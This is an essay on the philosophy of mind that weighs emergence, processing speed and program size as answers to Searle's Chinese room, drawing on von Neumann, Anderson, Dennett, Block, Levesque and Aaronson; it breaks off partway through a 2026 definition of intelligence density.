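The mathematician John von Neumann described a threshold for machines. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he started from a puzzle. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry out that description. Each machine should therefore be simpler than its builder. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated over long periods of evolution.

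His solution uses three devices, floating in a reservoir of spare parts:

- A constructor builds whatever machine its instructions describe.
- A copier duplicates any set of instructions, whatever they describe.
- A controller has the constructor build the new machine, has the copier duplicate the instructions, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

Suppose an engineer gives the three devices instructions that describe the devices themselves. They will build a second set containing the same instructions, and that set can build a third. This is not circular, because the devices exist before anyone writes their description. If the instructions also describe another machine, the system builds that too, and a random change to that machine's description passes to the next generation like a harmless mutation.

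In lectures at the University of Illinois the following year, von Neumann spoke of a "critical size" below which machines can build only simpler machines. Larger machines can build ones at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become explosive "if properly arranged". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, given a dozen or two kinds of simple part, but said he had no good estimate. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, points out that he thought self-copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it. He wanted to know how complicated something had to be before it could evolve into something more complicated.

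This comparison helps the defender of AI more than the atomic pile does. Every part of von Neumann's system follows fixed rules, so the system is a machine by Lucas's definition. The parts can be made of any suitable material, so the system can reproduce without anything biological. A million parts in a heap could not reproduce, so this new ability depends less on the number of parts than on reaching a certain level of organisation.

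But anyone watching the reservoir can see whether a machine has reproduced. Von Neumann defined complication as "the potentiality to do things", and Searle gives the room all the outward abilities of a Chinese speaker from the start. A threshold for abilities applies to understanding only if understanding is some kind of ability, and Searle denies that it is.

### More is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson made the general case for expecting large systems to have new properties. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could therefore use them to work out how large collections of particles behave. For example, physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold metals, thirty years before anyone explained it.

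One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. It turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it favours neither orientation, and neither do the laws that govern it. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but heavier atoms. In theory it should also turn inside out eventually, but nobody has observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugar that living things make always twists the same way and never turns inside out. Anderson says that in sugar the laws of symmetry are "not repealed, but broken".

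Across the series, the flipping gets slower until it is too slow to matter, and chemists then reasonably treat the lopsided shape as permanent. No single molecule marks the point where the shape begins to last, but a large enough difference of degree can look like a threshold to people who compare only the two ends. Anderson adds that phase transitions, the abrupt changes between states such as liquid and solid, become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Ordinary pieces of matter contain so many atoms that their departure from this limit is rarely noticeable.

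Anderson weakens one argument against understanding in programs. People who know exactly how a program handles symbols often say they can't see how understanding could come from it. Physicists who knew the laws of quantum mechanics couldn't see how superconductivity came from them either. But they could measure the resistance of cold metal, so they knew superconductivity existed, whereas people still disagree about whether programs understand anything.

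Anderson was cautious about extending his ideas, writing that there might be "no useful parallel" between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in truly complex biological and cultural ones. He ended with a joke in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that they have more money. Searle's view of large programs is similar to Hemingway's view of the rich, since he thinks they differ from small programs only in having more symbols.

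### Searle and the liquidity of water

In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Searle argues that processes in neurons cause consciousness, and that consciousness is a feature of the whole brain, as liquidity is a feature of water. No one can pick out one molecule in a glass of water and say it is wet, or point to one neuron and say it is thinking about someone's grandmother. In a talk, *Our shared condition*, he also compares a brain's shifts between consciousness and unconsciousness to water changing from liquid to solid.

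He is writing here about consciousness, which is more than grasping what words mean. But he connects the two, because he thinks a mental state can be about something only if the person could in principle become conscious of it.

If water can be wet when none of its molecules is, then a man who understands no Chinese might be part of a system that does. This is the systems reply in Searle's own terms. To answer it, he needs to explain why a program can't understand unless its individual steps do, when a brain can understand without any single neuron doing so, and he gives two reasons.

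The first is that neurons really cause things, while a simulated mind, like his simulated rainstorm, is only a model. Chalmers disagrees because a running program also has causes and effects, and liquidity doesn't settle which of them is right. Mercury, alcohol and molten iron are all liquids, so liquidity doesn't depend on one particular substance. But it does depend on real forces between molecules, and a simulation of water has no such forces between its stored numbers. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, would group liquidity with digestion, which needs more than the right computation, and would say that thinking needs only the right computation.

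Searle's second reason is that nothing is a symbol or a computation until somebody treats it as one. Molecules attract one another whether or not anyone is watching, but on his view a computer's voltages are 0s and 1s only because people read them that way. If he is right, a program could not cause anything at a higher level, however large it grew. Unlike his first reason, this one would rule out applying the model to programs, but it depends on a claim about interpretation, not on anything about water.

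Without that claim, the difference between brains and programs is a matter of evidence. Searle admits that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness and that explaining it may require a revolution in neurobiology. He is sure that they do, because people are conscious. To readers who find this impossible to imagine, he replies that life and electromagnetism once seemed just as mysterious. The Churchlands had made nearly the same reply to him about the dark room. Searle would say that he rules programs out by logic, not by failing to imagine how they could understand, but that argument again depends entirely on his claims about symbols.

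Some critics doubt that the comparison works even for brains. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, objects that we can see how molecules form a liquid but have no comparable account of how neurons form a thought. *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?* asks how Searle gets from the general lesson that small things explain many features of big ones to his particular claim about the brain. These objections apply at least as strongly to anyone who cites the wetness of water as a reason to expect understanding from a big program. To use water as more than an illustration, a defender of AI would need an explanation of how programs understand that is comparable to chemists' explanation of why water flows.

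### What counts as emergence

Some language model researchers call an ability "emergent" when it appears suddenly in larger models, or when nobody trained the model for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this usage is too loose. In their account, a property emerges when the parts of a system become organised, suddenly or gradually, so that a shorter description in new terms predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass, without following a single molecule.

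They list five conditions and say that the word usually applies when at least some of them hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly or abruptly into such an organisation, as in a phase transition.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- It finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
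- What it acquires on one task helps it with different ones.

These conditions concern what happens inside the system. If a programmer adds the last missing piece to a program and it suddenly starts to work, its performance has jumped, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call the result emergent. For the same reason, they hold that a jump in a language model's test scores cannot establish emergence by itself. They also doubt that such jumps are much like phase transitions, because temperature is a single number that an experimenter can turn up or down, while the "scale" of a language model covers billions of parameters that training adjusts one by one, along with an enormous body of text whose parts depend on one another.

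That difference leads them to separate two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, which is the kind found in physics, simple parts following simple rules produce complicated results. Brains, economies and language models show "knowledge-in" emergence, because they take in a great deal of structure from a complicated environment. Both kinds are possible, but the second is harder to establish, because training may have put the ability there. SAM is the extreme case. Its restaurant script was a compact and useful description of what happens in restaurants, but it did not emerge, because Schank's group had typed it in.

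This is a good rule for using the word "emergence", but it doesn't settle who or what understands. Children get most of their language from other people, and we still say they understand it. Liquidity is emergent but isn't understanding, and a system might acquire understanding through thorough training.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it can't draw an analogy between one of its functions and another. They define intelligence as solving many problems with few ideas, by adapting a compact concept to new uses. Physicists, for instance, apply the inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. They sum up capability with Anderson's phrase "more is different" and intelligence with "less is more". In September 2025 they judged that language models showed emergent capability at best. Models have become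 much more capable since then, but more successes alone would not meet this standard for intelligence. Researchers would have to show that a model achieved them with a small stock of reusable ideas.

Economy seems too strict a test of understanding a language, since a slow learner with a poor memory may still know what "lobster" means. Krakauer and colleagues give a more relevant example. People and monkeys can both learn two sets of paired symbols by laborious trial and error, and a characteristic pattern of activity then forms across neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. People can also form this pattern within minutes of hearing the task explained, which monkeys cannot do. Understanding a sentence has changed how a network of neurons is organised. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a language model. Doing so would interest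 Searle's critics more than another good score, though Searle could still call the result a rearrangement of symbols.

### How understanding would appear

Each comparison suggests a different pattern for researchers to look for, assuming they had some way to measure understanding.

| Comparison | What has to change | How understanding would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic pile | Size, given the right material and shape | Small responses that grow steeply near the critical size, then a runaway increase |
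| Self-reproducing machine | Organisation, which needs a minimum number of parts | Absent until the last essential part is in place, and lost if that part is removed |
| Anderson's molecules | Size | A gradual change that looks like a threshold when only small and large systems are compared |
| Freezing water | A condition other than size | A sudden change in a system that stays the same size |

Cooling, rather than size, causes the phase transition in the last row, although people often cite phase transitions as examples of what size can do. A cupful of water and a lake freeze at the same temperature, and adding water to the cup will not freeze it. Having a great many molecules only makes the change sharp. If understanding came about in this way, one program could understand while another with the same number of parameters understood nothing, perhaps because their makers had trained them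 differently, and enlarging the second program would not make it understand.

The table does not include speed. A pile in which each neutron has 1.1 successors on average is supercritical whether a generation lasts a hundred-millionth of a second or a year. The slower pile also reaches 13,800 neutrons, but takes longer.

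## Whether speed matters to understanding

Critics of Searle disagree about whether a slow system could understand as much as a fast one. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks slowness hides understanding from observers, so a slow Chinese room might understand Chinese without anyone noticing. Daniel Dennett thinks speed is part of intelligence, so a slow room lacks something that a faster system running the same program has.

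### How slow the room would be

Searle doesn't mention how long the man takes over each answer, but a language model makes it possible to estimate. The model writes one word or piece of a word (a word-piece) at a time. Many models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word-piece, but every parameter in use takes about one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses 10¹¹ parameters for each word-piece therefore needs roughly 2×10¹¹ operations to choose it. For a person who does one operation every ten seconds and never sleeps, that comes to

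2×10¹¹ × 10 seconds = 2×10¹² seconds ≈ 63,000 years.

The person has to work through the question in the same way before starting the reply. A question of ten word-pieces and a reply of twenty would take nearly two million years.

A computer that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, fewer than a single modern AI chip can do, would need two thousandths of a second for each word-piece. It would be 10¹⁵ times as fast as the person. By coincidence, the Churchlands say the man waves his magnet too slowly by the same factor.

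Pinker bases his argument on that comparison in *How the Mind Works* (1997), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. He says that waving a magnet slows electromagnetic waves until people no longer see them as light. Searle, he argues, has similarly slowed mental computation to "a range in which we humans no longer think of it as understanding", because understanding is usually much faster. He adds that Searle is only exploring how people use the English word "understand", which they hesitate to apply outside stereotypical conditions.

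The objection about speed is a good one against anyone who thinks the room doesn't understand because its answers come late. Searle's reason is that the man doesn't know what the symbols mean. If the man worked 10¹⁵ times faster, so that he answered at the pace of ordinary conversation, he would presumably still not know which symbol meant "hamburger". A reader who shares Searle's intuition about the slow man will probably have it about the fast one too, in which case slowness can't have produced it. But nobody has much idea what it would be like to do a hundred trillion sums a second, so an intuition about the fast man isn't strong evidence either.

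### Dennett on acting in time

Dennett discusses speed using *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic had objected that no such being could have a brain, because even five points on a flat surface can't all be wired to one another without two wires crossing. Dennett answers that signals can take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be as interconnected as you like, but the waiting would make it slow.

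He thinks this slowness would matter because speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. An animal that can't work out what is happening around it fast enough to look after itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is. So he thinks it is no accident that brains use all three dimensions.

Dennett extends the same reasoning from the brain's shape to its architecture. He thinks a computer that does one thing at a time would probably take far too long over some tasks, such as recognising patterns and searching memory, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light, and that only a machine that does a great many things at once could do them in time. He doesn't claim to have proved this.

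Dennett's last step is the most speculative. If each neuron computes with the molecules inside it, an electronic model of it might never keep up, since the model's parts would be bigger and slower than the molecules. In that case no digital computer could control the quick, intelligent behaviour of a normal person. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that molecules could not pass on their results quickly enough to help a neuron in this way, and Dennett conceded that the idea was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

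Even so, he said he would bet a considerable sum that an organic brain was controlling any entity he saw moving about as cleverly as C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. He cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the best parallel computers of the day. A single AI chip can now do roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, although chip and brain operations may not be comparable. Language models can already do the conversational part of what C3PO does, in real time and without an organic brain. This makes the biological step look less likely than it did in 1987, but the point about acting in time doesn't depend on that step.

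### Slowing the world as well

Suppose a system takes time t to respond to an event, and its response is useless after time d. It responds in time if t is no more than d. If the system and its surroundings both become s times slower, these times become st and sd, so the system meets the same deadlines as before. No particular speed is therefore necessary for responding in time.

Dennett accepts this, saying that in a universe where the events that mattered unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent being could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He denies that any critical speed produces a "mysterious emergent effect". In his view, speed matters relative to the surroundings, and slowing down the outside world would do just as well as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense".

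Suppose a computer runs both a simulated town and the program controlling one of the town's inhabitants. Halving the computer's speed slows the buses and the inhabitant equally, so the inhabitant still dodges them just as well. By Dennett's standard, the inhabitant is equally intelligent at any speed, even if the computer completes only one step every thousand years.

More strangely, Dennett's standard implies that a being could lose its intelligence just by moving to another universe. He says that his slow being would be "worse than moronic" if someone brought it into ours, although nothing inside it would have changed. This is reasonable for practical intelligence, just as a polar bear is badly adapted to the desert even though it is the same bear. But if the being knew what the word "lobster" meant in its own universe, it is hard to see why it would stop knowing when it arrived in ours.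 Dennett asks whether some people with Parkinson's disease are demented or have otherwise normal brains that are terribly slow, and he remarks that the condition is equally crippling either way. That is true, but the answer matters for whether such a patient follows what visitors are saying.

Slowness matters less in conversation than in dodging buses. A story about a lobster dinner doesn't change while the reader thinks about it, so a slow reader only has to answer before the questioner gives up. Some questions do go out of date. An answer to "Is it raining?" that takes two million years is useless, but it could still come from a system that knew what "raining" meant. A person who needs an afternoon and a dictionary to read a letter in French may well understand it by evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do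 would show nothing about our own ability to understand the languages we speak.

Dennett makes a good case that acting intelligently requires enough speed for the circumstances, but his case does not extend to understanding what a sentence means.

### A machine that takes a step every thousand years

The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, imagines a computer that goes through one cycle every 1,000 years and takes billions of years to finish a computation. Its parts might even lie scattered for 999 of every 1,000 years and be put together only for the next step. None of this would change which computation it was carrying out. If running a certain program is enough to produce a conscious experience, such as a toothache, then this machine would have that experience too when it ran the program. Maudlin calls that "exceedingly odd" but sees no way to turn the oddness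 into a rational objection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia presents this as a disagreement with Dennett, and takes Maudlin to conclude that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. But Maudlin doesn't mention Dennett in the passage, and he is discussing consciousness, not the understanding of language. He shows that someone who already believes the right program is sufficient for consciousness has no reason to make an exception for slow machines. He doesn't show that a slow machine is conscious or understands anything.

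Maudlin goes on to deny that running a program is sufficient for consciousness, for a reason unrelated to speed. He describes an imaginary machine called Olympia, which in one run only moves an arm along a row of water troughs, filling some and emptying others. A huge amount of other machinery stands still, ready for inputs that never come. Without that machinery Olympia wouldn't count as running the program, yet Maudlin finds it incredible that parts which do nothing could determine whether Olympia has a toothache. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that he misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible. Maudlin's remarks about slow machines don't depend on who is right about Olympia.

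Maudlin also says that understanding seems to be more of a disposition than consciousness is. A toothache happens at a particular time, but whether someone understands Chinese depends partly on what they would do if asked other questions. This suggests that the disagreement with Dennett is about which abilities understanding requires. The man with the rule book can eventually answer any question sensibly, but not before the questioner dies. Dennett cares about answering in time because he is thinking about creatures that have to survive, but the ordinary idea of knowing what a word means doesn't seem to require speed.

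The Churchlands agree with Maudlin on this point, although they object to Searle's room on other grounds. They mention the temptation to complain that the room is absurdly slow, but they don't base their objection on this. They write that their imagined brain made of 10¹⁴ people would be "large, slow, oddly made but still functional".

### What a speed requirement costs

A program specifies which step follows which, and the same steps can follow one another quickly or slowly. Anyone who makes speed necessary for having a mind therefore has to give something up. Dennett describes two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other and made of beer cans tied together with string. The fast machine can guide a body through the world and the slow one can't. He says that for this reason we may call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse the title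 to its slow twin. An argument follows:

1. Both machines run the same program.
2. Only the fast machine has a mind.
3. Running that program is therefore not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle set out to prove that having the right program is not enough for understanding. Dennett writes that it is indeed not enough, unless the "right program" means one that can run at the right speed. He compares a defender of the program alone to someone who insists that the software for a missile defence system could definitely be written, but would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

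A defender of machine understanding can accept the conclusion, because Dennett and Searle hold it for different reasons. Dennett's version of strong AI is that a suitably programmed computer has a mind if it is fast enough to work with the senses and limbs of a body. On this view, hardware matters only for its speed, which silicon can supply as well as nerve tissue can, and perhaps better. Searle's wording leaves some room for this. In the version Dennett quotes, strong AI is a claim about a programmed computer "with the right inputs and outputs", and one could argue that an output is not right if it comes far too late.

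Searle thinks speed would make no difference. He often conceded that a device made of silicon chips might match the inputs and outputs of a human brain in real time, but he denied that this would be a reason to think it had a mind. He told Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", and wrote that a robot which coped well in the world "might be a total zombie", with nothing going on in its mind. A speed requirement gives Dennett grounds for saying that the man with the rule book is not a fair example of strong AI, but Searle can replace the man with the fast silicon device. Even if understanding requires speed, they would still disagree about what is sufficient for it.

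Dennett objects that if Searle is right, nobody could ever tell from the outside which things have minds. For example, the brains of left-handed people might only mimic real minds, and asking them wouldn't help. He concludes that Searle's real subject is consciousness, and that Searle never considers whether a system might grasp meanings without being conscious. The complaint is fair, since Searle's argument is officially about syntax and semantics, but it doesn't show that fast machines grasp meanings.

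A defender could also require speed only for practical intelligence, not for understanding. The program could then still be sufficient for understanding, and the defender would concede nothing to Searle. However, the defender would have to accept that a person with a pencil could bring about an understanding of one short question over two million years. That sounds absurd, but no more so than Maudlin's thousand-year steps. For understanding a language, this seems the better choice, since Dennett's arguments for speed are all about action.

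### Experiments on speed and the attribution of mind

In four studies, the psychologists Morewedge, Preston and Wegner found that people see the most mind in things that move at about human speed (*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, 2007).

In the first study, 240 volunteers rated people, animals, plants and rocks for how fast they move and how much they appear to have a mind. Among creatures with brains, those that move at middling speeds tended to get the highest mind ratings. A curve that peaked at those speeds accounted for 37 percent of the variation in the mind ratings, and a straight line for only 6 percent. An animal's brain weight did not predict its mind rating. But the volunteers already had opinions about animals such as sloths and houseflies, and those opinions may have had nothing to do with speed.

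In the second study, 63 students watched films of robots, moving shapes and plastic figures at slow, medium and fast speeds. The slow versions ran at 7 to 45 percent of the medium speed, and the fast versions at 2.5 to 8 times the medium speed. The students gave the highest ratings for consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence at medium speed, and were especially reluctant to attribute a mind to the fastest figures. In the third study, 49 students watched people walking down a city street. They rated those walking at a normal pace, about 1.35 metres a second, as smarter and more competent than those walking at roughly half or one and a half times that speed, and rated the slowest walkers lowest.

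The fourth study resembles Dennett's idea of slowing down the outside world. Ninety-four students watched a cartoon of a purple blob eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob's speed stayed the same, while the people in the background moved at that speed, a third of it or 3.3 times it. Students rated the blob as having the most mind when its speed matched the people's. Relative speed therefore seems to affect judgements about minds, as Dennett says it affects practical intelligence. But the effect was small, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings, and was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

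Later work has complicated the finding. Zhuzha's undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others* (2011), did not find the effect when walkers stayed within the normal range of human speeds. In *Timescale Halo* (2014), Hernandez, Preston and Hepler showed the original street films to 51 students and asked about a wider range of traits. Walkers at a normal pace again scored higher on good traits such as planning and warmth, averaging 4.89 out of 7, against 4.22 for slow walkers and 4.68 for fast ones. But they scored lower than slow walkers on bad traits such as being deceptive, which takes a mind as much as planning does. A second study with 96 students found the same pattern and traced it to how positively the students felt about each walker overall. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that people like those who walk at a normal pace and may not be crediting them with more mind.

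Their evidence is weaker for bad traits than for good ones. In the first group, the difference between slow and normal walkers came mostly from ratings of irritability, while ratings of deceptiveness hardly differed. The average they report for fast walkers on bad traits, 4.69, also doesn't match their trait-by-trait figures, which average 4.40. More relevant here, the students rated walkers at all three speeds as almost equally conscious, at 5.16, 5.24 and 5.22.

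Other cues can also outweigh speed in people's judgments of a robot. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated one robot as more intelligent and more likely to have agency than a second robot, even though they thought the second moved at a more human pace.

These experiments give Pinker some support, since they suggest that pace can sway judgements about minds for no good reason. But they varied how fast things moved, not how fast they thought, and the slowest film ran at about a fourteenth of normal speed, whereas the man with a pencil in the Chinese room is slower than a computer by a factor of 10¹⁵. They also don't establish that the judgements about slow things are the mistaken ones. The slow walkers had minds, so people probably underrated them. But the plastic Godzilla had no mind, so the students who watched it move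 at a human pace judged it less accurately than those who watched it crawl. The same bias could lead people to credit a chatbot with understanding because it replies at the pace of a person typing.

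## Program size, lookup tables and computational complexity

A program can run faster or slower without changing, but its size depends on how it works. Two programs can give the same replies even though one works out each reply and the other, a lookup table, only finds replies stored in advance. Several computer scientists think this difference counts against Searle. They argue that nobody could build a lookup table able to hold a conversation, and that any program small enough to build would need something like understanding to hold one.

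### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known lookup table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against behaviourists, who might define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

He starts from every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are a great many, but the number is finite. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sense. To keep the character consistent, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

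1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

This goes on until the hour is up. The machine always replies sensibly, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence of his own ability.

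Block adds in a note that the copying is not what makes the machine unintelligent. If a cosmic accident had produced the same tapes, the machine would be just as stupid, because all it does is search a list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Many kinds of processing might qualify, and Martians who thought very differently from us could still be intelligent. Block thinks the processing needs a certain "richness", but admits he can't say much about what that is.

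Searle and Block therefore agree that good answers are not enough. Block mentions a person who memorises replies in Chinese while understanding only English. But he doesn't conclude that no program could think. In another note he says that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that what matters is whether their states affect one another as our mental states do.

### How fast the table grows

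If an interrogator can choose among b remarks at each turn, a conversation with n such turns can go bⁿ ways. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings of sentences. The programmers could save space by storing a tree with a single reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's fifty sentences multiply the number of branches. The tree would still have 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

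The table grows exponentially, because each extra remark multiplies its size. In polynomial growth, the resources needed rise as a fixed power of the conversation's length, such as n² or n³. A program whose needs grow polynomially may be practical for long conversations, while one whose needs grow exponentially soon becomes impossible. A language model with 10¹² parameters of sixteen bits each takes up 1.6×10¹³ bits, whether the conversation is one sentence long or a hundred.

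The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a lookup table could keep talking if only the laws of physics limited its size. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information. The low figure for information allows for the fact that English is fairly predictable. Each second of talk then carries 16.7 bits and multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the table needs at least one bit for each conversation, the longest one it can cover is

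t = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first imagines a store 6.9 billion light years in radius, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide. It could cover 36.6 seconds of conversation, or about 120 words. Making the radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals would take billions of years to cross such a store, and if they must arrive during the conversation, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A store a mile in radius, holding a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words.

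This result is strong for pure lookup tables, but it doesn't cover a mixed program that stores some replies and uses tricks for the rest, which Block had suggested as a more practical machine. It also doesn't refute Block's main argument, which requires only that his machine be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, a logically possible machine that has this capacity but isn't intelligent refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. Shieber's result does mean that if we meet something that talks sensibly for an hour, we can rule out that it is a pure lookup table.

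### Levesque's addition room

Shieber's calculation doesn't show what a smaller program would have to do instead. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque looked for an answer in a task that everyone understands. He was disputing Searle's claim that the man could memorise the whole rule book and still know no Chinese. Levesque says this depends on the book. If it taught Chinese through English, with vocabulary and grammar, the man would end up knowing Chinese. Levesque thinks memorising any real book that produced the right conversation would also leave him knowing Chinese, though he grants that nobody knows what such a book would contain.

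Levesque replaces Chinese with addition in Searle's thought experiment. A man who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. His book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down to twenty levels. He goes to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and so on through the list, until he reaches a single entry, which is the sum. He copies it out. Levesque agrees with Searle that this man is not adding, even if he has memorised the book.

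The book needs an entry for every possible list:

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰

Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, which is Levesque's generous estimate, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Leaving most of the entries out wouldn't help. If the book had room for 10²⁰ sums, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

A pamphlet can do the same job with a hundred-entry table of the sums of any two digits and instructions for using it. To add 7 to 058, the man looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, so he writes 5 and carries 1. He looks up 1 and 5 and finds 06, so he writes 6 and carries 0. Finally he looks up 0 and 0 and writes 0, giving 065. He works down a column of twenty digits this way, then takes the carry to the next column on the left. At three lookups per digit, ten columns take 600 lookups. Levesque says that anyone who learns this pamphlet has learned to add,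 and most people would agree, since it is roughly what they learned at school.

The pamphlet also contains a table, so having a table can't by itself disqualify the giant book. Levesque also considers larger tables, including one that handles two digits at a time and needs 10,000 entries. Another stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers and needs 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. If a man uses either table to work through a list of twenty numbers, Levesque counts him as adding. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the man could look up the answer in the largest table in one step, and Levesque would not say that the man knew how to add.

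That last case shows that size matters only indirectly. The same table of 10²⁰ entries serves both a man who adds and a man who doesn't, but only the first has a procedure that would also work for longer lists. Large tasks matter because they rule out the alternatives to such a procedure.

Levesque proves only that the giant book can't exist. He then argues, persuasively, that any workable method that gets no outside help must take the numbers apart and combine partial results, and that we would call such a method addition however strange it looked. Similarly, a method from 1962 that multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n^1.58 steps is still multiplication, even though it looks quite different from the usual method, which takes about n² steps.

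He finally extends the argument from addition to Chinese, and thinks it ludicrous that a trick could produce unrestricted conversation when no trick can produce the sums of twenty numbers. This works as an argument against a lookup table, but the example of addition can't settle whether Searle is right. A general method for getting sums right is simply a method of adding, whereas Searle denies that a general method for getting Chinese replies right amounts to knowing what they mean.

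### What compactness would explain

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets out the wider argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Critics of Searle say his example encourages people to picture a program that works like a giant table. They agree that the table would understand nothing, but say it could never exist. If the program is compact and efficient instead, we have to explain how something so small can reply so well, and the natural explanation is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

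Aaronson finds this "extremely interesting" but does not endorse it, saying he is reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter. He notes the odd consequence that two programs could give exactly the same replies, yet only one would be sentient, because the resources it needed grew polynomially.

Aaronson uses the table to make a different point, against Roger Penrose, who holds that people can do things no computer could. Aaronson assumes that people need to exchange at most some finite amount of information, say 10²⁰ bits, before deciding that someone is conscious. A table of every conversation up to that length would be finite, which proves, given the assumption, that a computer could in principle pass any such test. Someone who thinks that computers can't pass has to argue that passing would take too much time, memory or program text.

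Such a person could speculate that every successful program would be about as wasteful as the table. In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it, since mathematicians couldn't yet prove much simpler statements about how much computation a task requires. Language models have since made the speculation look very unlikely for ordinary conversation, because they generate fluent conversation about almost anything and fit on existing computers.

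Aaronson credits several earlier writers with bringing computing resources into the dispute with Searle. One of them, the computer scientist Ian Parberry, complained that Searle imagined a world in which computation uses no resources. Parberry held that a system can have knowledge without understanding, and that understanding is a way of doing mental work with limited resources. He accepted that a symbol-processing program might in principle have a mind, but thought that designing, building or running one would probably take more resources than anyone could supply.

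The last part was a forecast, and programs that converse fluently now exist. Parberry's account of understanding is harder to test. If understanding is just a way of saving computational resources, a compact program that converses well has some understanding and a giant table has none. But Searle would not accept that account, and no theorem about resources could force him to. Knowing what "lobster" means may well be useful to a person short of time, but that doesn't explain what the knowledge consists of.

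Daniel Dennett had already put this kind of argument to Block at a conference in 1978. Dennett proposed adding a condition to the behaviourist definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also asked whether an intelligent system must avoid the explosion entirely or only delay it for long enough. If delaying it is enough, an improved version of his table might count as intelligent. If not, humans may not count as intelligent, since our brains may also only delay it.

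Block then described machines that would avoid this combinatorial explosion but that he still thought unintelligent. One calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to work out what the person would type. It needs enormous resources, but each extra minute of conversation takes about as much computation as the minute before. Others simulate the person's neurons or psychological mechanisms instead. Block admits that he gives only part of an argument against these machines, and David Chalmers would disagree with him about the one that simulates neurons, which Chalmers thinks would have a mind. They disagree about which causal relations a simulation shares with the person it copies, so how fast the required computation grows would not settle the matter.

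### A measure of generalisation

A proposal from 2026 turns the contrast between a table and a method into a number. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system as

I = log₂ N / C

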